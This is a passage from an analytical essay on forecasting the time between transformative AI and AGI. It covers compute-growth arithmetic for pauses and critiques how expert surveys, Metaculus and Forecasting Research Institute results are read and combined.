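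The effect of a pause also depends on what it stops. Suppose effective compute grows twelvefold a year, close to recent measurements, with threefold coming from better algorithms and fourfold from more computing power. A gap of two orders of magnitude would then take 1.9 years to close. The table shows the effect of a two-year pause that begins as soon as TAI arrives. It leaves out any speed-up from AI and the time a training run takes.

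| What happens during the two years | Years from TAI to AGI |
| --- | --- |
| No pause | 1.9 |
| Nobody may train with more compute, but companies keep buying chips and improving algorithms | 2.0 |
| Companies also stop adding chips, but keep improving algorithms | 3.0 |
| All progress stops | 3.9 |

In the second row, developers have two years' worth of extra chips and better algorithms when the pause ends, and their first large training run is enough for AGI. The pause delays AGI by less than two months. A limit on training runs would need to last longer, or come with limits on chips, to have much effect. Governments could probably enforce limits on chips more easily than limits on algorithms, because chip factories cost billions of dollars and are hard to hide, while research on algorithms takes much less equipment.

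A pause has a larger proportional effect when the technical gap is short. A two-year halt in progress would lengthen a 6.7-year gap by about 30%, but a 1.3-year gap by about 150%. The more AI speeds up research, the more the calendar gap depends on political decisions that a compute-based model doesn't include.

A forecaster should treat a possible pause as a separate scenario instead of adding its average length to every date. Suppose the technical gap is 1.3 years and there is a one-in-four chance that all progress stops for three years after TAI. AGI then comes 1.3 years after TAI if there is no pause, or 4.3 years after if there is one. Adding the average pause would give a gap of about two years, which occurs in neither scenario.

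Kokotajlo and Lifland now avoid the question by forecasting what would happen if development went as fast as technically feasible. Anyone using their later dates to predict what will actually happen therefore has to account for the chance of a pause.

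## What surveys and forecasting questions say about the gap

Surveys and forecasting websites offer a partial check on compute-based estimates of the gap, because they combine many people's judgements instead of relying on one model. However, the best-known questions are about when AI will reach some level of ability, not when growth will rise tenfold. Small changes in wording can also move the answers by decades.

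### Every task or every occupation

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, surveyed researchers who publish at leading AI conferences in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, report the results of the 2023 survey, which had 2,778 respondents. Two of its questions describe almost the same level of ability:

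- **High-level machine intelligence** exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task" and do it both better and at lower cost than people.
- **Full automation of labour** arrives when, for any occupation, people could build machines that do it better and more cheaply than human workers.

Both questions came with instructions to "think feasibility, not adoption" and to ignore work where being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury. Both also include physical work and require machines to be cheaper than people, so both milestones are harder to reach than AGI.

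The combined answers gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task by 2047 and every occupation by 2116. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that the corresponding dates in the latest survey, which AI Impacts ran in December 2024 and published in September 2026, were 2042 and 2098.

| Survey | 50% chance for every task | 50% chance for every occupation | Difference |
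| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

These differences can't be compute gaps. An occupation is made up of tasks, so machines that can do every task can also do every occupation, or very nearly. The date for occupations should be about the same as the date for tasks, or earlier. At the growth rate Cotra assumed in 2020, a 56-year difference would correspond to about 22 orders of magnitude of effective compute, roughly the width of her range of training requirements. Growth might slow in later decades, which would reduce that number, but the compute gap between two descriptions of nearly the same system should be near zero at any growth rate.

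The gap also depends on the probability chosen. In the 2023 survey, the dates for a 10% chance were 2027 and 2037, only ten years apart. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) recalculated the results with the original method and found a gap of 20 years at a 20% chance and 733 years at an 80% chance. Some respondents thought full automation would never happen, which pushes the later dates for occupations centuries into the future.

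### Possible explanations

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* describes full automation as requiring economic deployment as well as capability. That requirement would make the later date reasonable, but the question excluded adoption. Some respondents may have considered adoption anyway, since the word "occupation" brings to mind employers, licences and trade unions.

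Grace and colleagues don't know what causes the difference, but they point to two differences between the questions. Only the question about tasks told respondents to assume that science continues without major disruption. Before the question about occupations, respondents estimated when AI could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. They also named an occupation they expected to be among the last to become automatable, and estimated when that would happen. Someone who has just been thinking about the hardest job to automate will probably give a later date than someone asked about "every task" in the abstract.

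The same thing could happen with questions about AGI. A forecaster who pictures a capable office assistant may give a much earlier date than one who goes through the professions looking for exceptions, even if both use the same definition.

The format of the answer matters too. Half of the respondents gave the number of years until a milestone had a 10%, 50% or 90% chance of being feasible. The other half gave the chance that it would be feasible within a certain number of years. Adamczewski's tables of the raw answers allow a comparison of the medians:

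| What respondents had to estimate in 2023 | Every task | Every occupation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Years until a 10% chance | 5 | 40 |
| Years until a 50% chance | 20 | 70 |
| Years until a 90% chance | 50 | 100 |
| Chance within 10 years | 10% | 0% |
| Chance within 20 years | 30% | 2% |
| Chance within 40 years (tasks) or 50 years (occupations) | 50% | 10% |

The median answer put a 50% chance of automating every task 20 years away when respondents estimated years, but didn't reach 50% until 40 years when they estimated probabilities. After Grace and colleagues fitted a probability distribution to each person's answers and averaged the distributions, the results from the two formats still differed by 17 years. A compute gap of two orders of magnitude might take only two to seven years to close, so a survey of this kind could easily miss a real gap of that size or report one that doesn't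 exist.

Adamczewski deals with the problem by combining the answers about tasks and occupations into a single forecast. Its median is 2073, with a 20% chance by 2048 and 80% by 2103. Combining them is reasonable for someone who wants a date for full automation and has no reason to trust one question more than the other. He also found that people report the results for tasks far more often than those for occupations, so a reader may have seen only the earlier date, 2047. But the combined forecast can't help with the gap between TAI and AGI, since neither question is about TAI.

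No single date represents the respondents well. In Adamczewski's version, the middle half of them gave chances of full automation by 2048 that ranged from 1% to 60%. Many respondents thought the automation of occupations by 2100 was almost certain, and many others thought it was almost impossible. A median that falls between these two groups can move by decades when a few people change their minds.

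The sample also has weaknesses. In 2024, AI Impacts invited 19,874 researchers and got replies from about 10%. Portfolio notes that researchers at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented because those companies now publish less at the conferences AI Impacts drew its list from. The answers were more than 18 months old when published, so they don't reflect the progress of 2025 and 2026.

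### Metaculus and the Forecasting Research Institute

Metaculus is a website where anyone can post forecasts and update them at any time. On 26 July 2026, the median forecasts in its list of AGI questions were August 2028 for "weakly general AI" and October 2032 for the "first general AI system". About 1,800 people had answered the first question and 1,900 the second. Grace and colleagues cite a Metaculus median that fell from 2039 in 2023 to 2031 in 2025.

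Both questions require a system to pass specific tests, which for the stricter target include robotics. The four years between them are the gap between a lower and a higher bar for general ability, not an estimate of the time from TAI to AGI. A system could pass the easier tests and still have little effect on economic growth.

The Forecasting Research Institute uses a much more demanding definition of AGI, under which an AI must be better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports forecasts from the institute's April and May 2026 survey. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the institute's panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming that happens, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters, who are people with exceptionally good records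 in forecasting competitions.

That condition makes the dates earlier than they would be without it. If there is an 80% chance of AGI this century, and a 50% chance that it arrives by 2050 if it arrives this century, the overall chance by 2050 is 40%, so the date with an overall chance of 50% must be later. The 2042 and 2047 dates from AI Impacts don't have this condition, so comparing them directly with the institute's 2050 understates how much the two groups disagree.

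*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes the institute's panel of computer scientists, economists and other specialists, who answer monthly surveys. One of the results is easy to misread. The institute gave the experts several scenarios for 2030, including one with "rapid" AI progress, and asked what share of the panel would say in 2030 that each was the closest match to what had happened. The average answer for the rapid scenario was 23%. According to a comment on *Introducing LEAP*, a post about the panel, the institute first presented this figure as the probability of rapid progress.

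An expert could be certain that progress won't be rapid and still answer 23%, because some colleagues will disagree. The institute corrected its report. Using the original figure as a probability of TAI would have been wrong both because it wasn't the probability of rapid progress and because rapid progress in AI doesn't necessarily mean tenfold growth.

### Whether researchers expect AGI to be enough

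The AI Impacts surveys include a question that connects general AI with something close to TAI. Respondents had to assume that high-level machine intelligence exists and estimate the chance that global technological progress would speed up dramatically. The median answer was 20% within two years and 80% within thirty.

If one person had given both median answers, they would expect the speed-up to come between two and thirty years after general AI. Spreading the probability evenly over that period would put the 50% point at 16 years, while concentrating it in the early years could put it at about eight. Either way, the median respondent seems to think that machines able to do everything would probably lead to a dramatic speed-up, but probably not quickly.

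This suggests that AGI could come well before TAI, at least if TAI means that the change has already happened. The delay would have to come from slow adoption, the time needed to build factories and laboratories, or the difficulty of finding new ideas. Human labour can't be the bottleneck, since the machines in the question can do every task.

There are two reasons to be careful with this result. Faster technological progress isn't the same as faster economic growth, and the progress might take further years to show up in output. More importantly, the question covers only what follows high-level machine intelligence. Someone who expects AI to transform research several years before that, as Cotra does, has no clear way to say so.

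The median answers were the same in 2016, 2022 and 2023, while the forecast date for automating every task moved 14 years earlier and the date for automating every occupation moved first 28 years later and then 48 years earlier. Researchers may have a firmer view of what general AI would do than of when it will arrive, but people also give round numbers like 20% and 80% when they aren't sure.

Respondents were less sceptical of the argument that once AI does nearly all research and development, a feedback loop could make technological progress more than ten times as fast in under five years. The median respondent thought there was about an even chance that this argument was broadly correct. Someone can accept that such a speed-up *could* happen and still expect something to prevent it, so this result isn't a forecast that it will happen.

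### Why subtracting medians doesn't work

Subtracting one forecaster's median for TAI from another's median for AGI is not a reliable way to estimate the gap. Among the forecasts that Grace and colleagues list, Samotsvety's median for AGI was 2043, while Cotra's and Karnofsky's medians for TAI were 2040 and 2060. Subtracting Cotra's date puts AGI three years after TAI, and subtracting Karnofsky's puts it 17 years before. Neither number is any forecaster's estimate of the gap, and both mostly reflect Cotra and Karnofsky's disagreement about TAI.

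The method can fail even when the same people answer both questions. Suppose three forecasters give these dates:

| Forecaster | TAI | AGI | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 2030 | 2029 | −1 year |
| B | 2035 | 2060 | 25 years |
| C | 2050 | 2049 | −1 year |
| Median | 2035 | 2049 | −1 year |

The median AGI date is 14 years later than the median TAI date, yet two of the three forecasters expect AGI first. The median gap has to be calculated from the last column, which requires matching each forecaster's AGI date with their TAI date. AI Impacts couldn't match answers this way for tasks and occupations because different participants answered the two questions, as *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* explains.

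Averages don't have this problem when the same people give both dates, because the average gap equals the difference between the average dates. But a few extreme answers can make an average useless. Grace and colleagues recorded "never" as 100 million years, and in Adamczewski's table the average time until a 50% chance of automating every occupation is 784,000 years.

Lifland's and Kokotajlo's forecasts are more informative because each gives dates for several milestones, so the intervals between milestones come from one person's view of how AI will develop. However, their milestones aren't TAI and AGI.

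Larger surveys can also show how individuals' expectations fit together if the same people answer two yes-or-no questions. If 90% expect one thing and 60% expect another, at least 30% must expect the first without the second. Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) surveyed American adults and Anthropic staff in *The AI expectations gap*. Of the staff, 91% expected that AI could make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, and over half expected that it could do at least 80% of their own current work by then. Unless "over half" means nearly everyone, a good number of them expect AI to be capable of such a discovery before it can do 80% of their work. This fits the view that AI can have large effects before it is general, though one discovery is a much smaller effect than tenfold growth.

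Sacher and colleagues also found that people who thought AI would do more of their own work expected higher unemployment, and that the relationship was very similar for American workers and Anthropic's staff. The two groups seem to disagree more about what AI will be able to do than about how that would affect the economy. However, unemployment is a poor proxy for growth, since AI could replace many workers without making the economy grow ten times as fast.

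The news site Cybernews polled 103 AI researchers about AGI in early October 2026. It defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks outside its original training. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026), 22.3% said AGI already exists, and another 24.3% expected it within two years.

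For the researchers who think AGI is already here, AGI came before TAI in the realised sense, because world growth hasn't risen tenfold. But a definition of AGI that requires "a wide range" of tasks is much easier to meet than one that requires essentially all of them. Under the stricter definition, the same researchers might put AGI much later, perhaps after TAI.

The poll also suggests that many researchers wouldn't accept a number of orders of magnitude of compute as a full description of the gap. Just over half, 52.4%, thought AGI needs a fundamental breakthrough, and only 19.4% thought current methods are enough. The poll is weak evidence, though, because the sample is small and the answers are somewhat inconsistent. Only 20 people thought current methods are enough, but 23 said AGI already exists, so at least three people believe AGI has arrived but didn't say that the methods used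 to build it are sufficient.

A survey could measure the gap more directly by asking each person when AI capable of causing tenfold growth will arrive, when AI that can do essentially all cognitive tasks will arrive, and how likely the second is to come before the first. Researchers would also have to tell respondents whether to assume that firms have already adopted the technology and built the equipment it needs. They could reduce the effect of wording by randomly varying the order of the questions and asking some people for years and others for probabilities.
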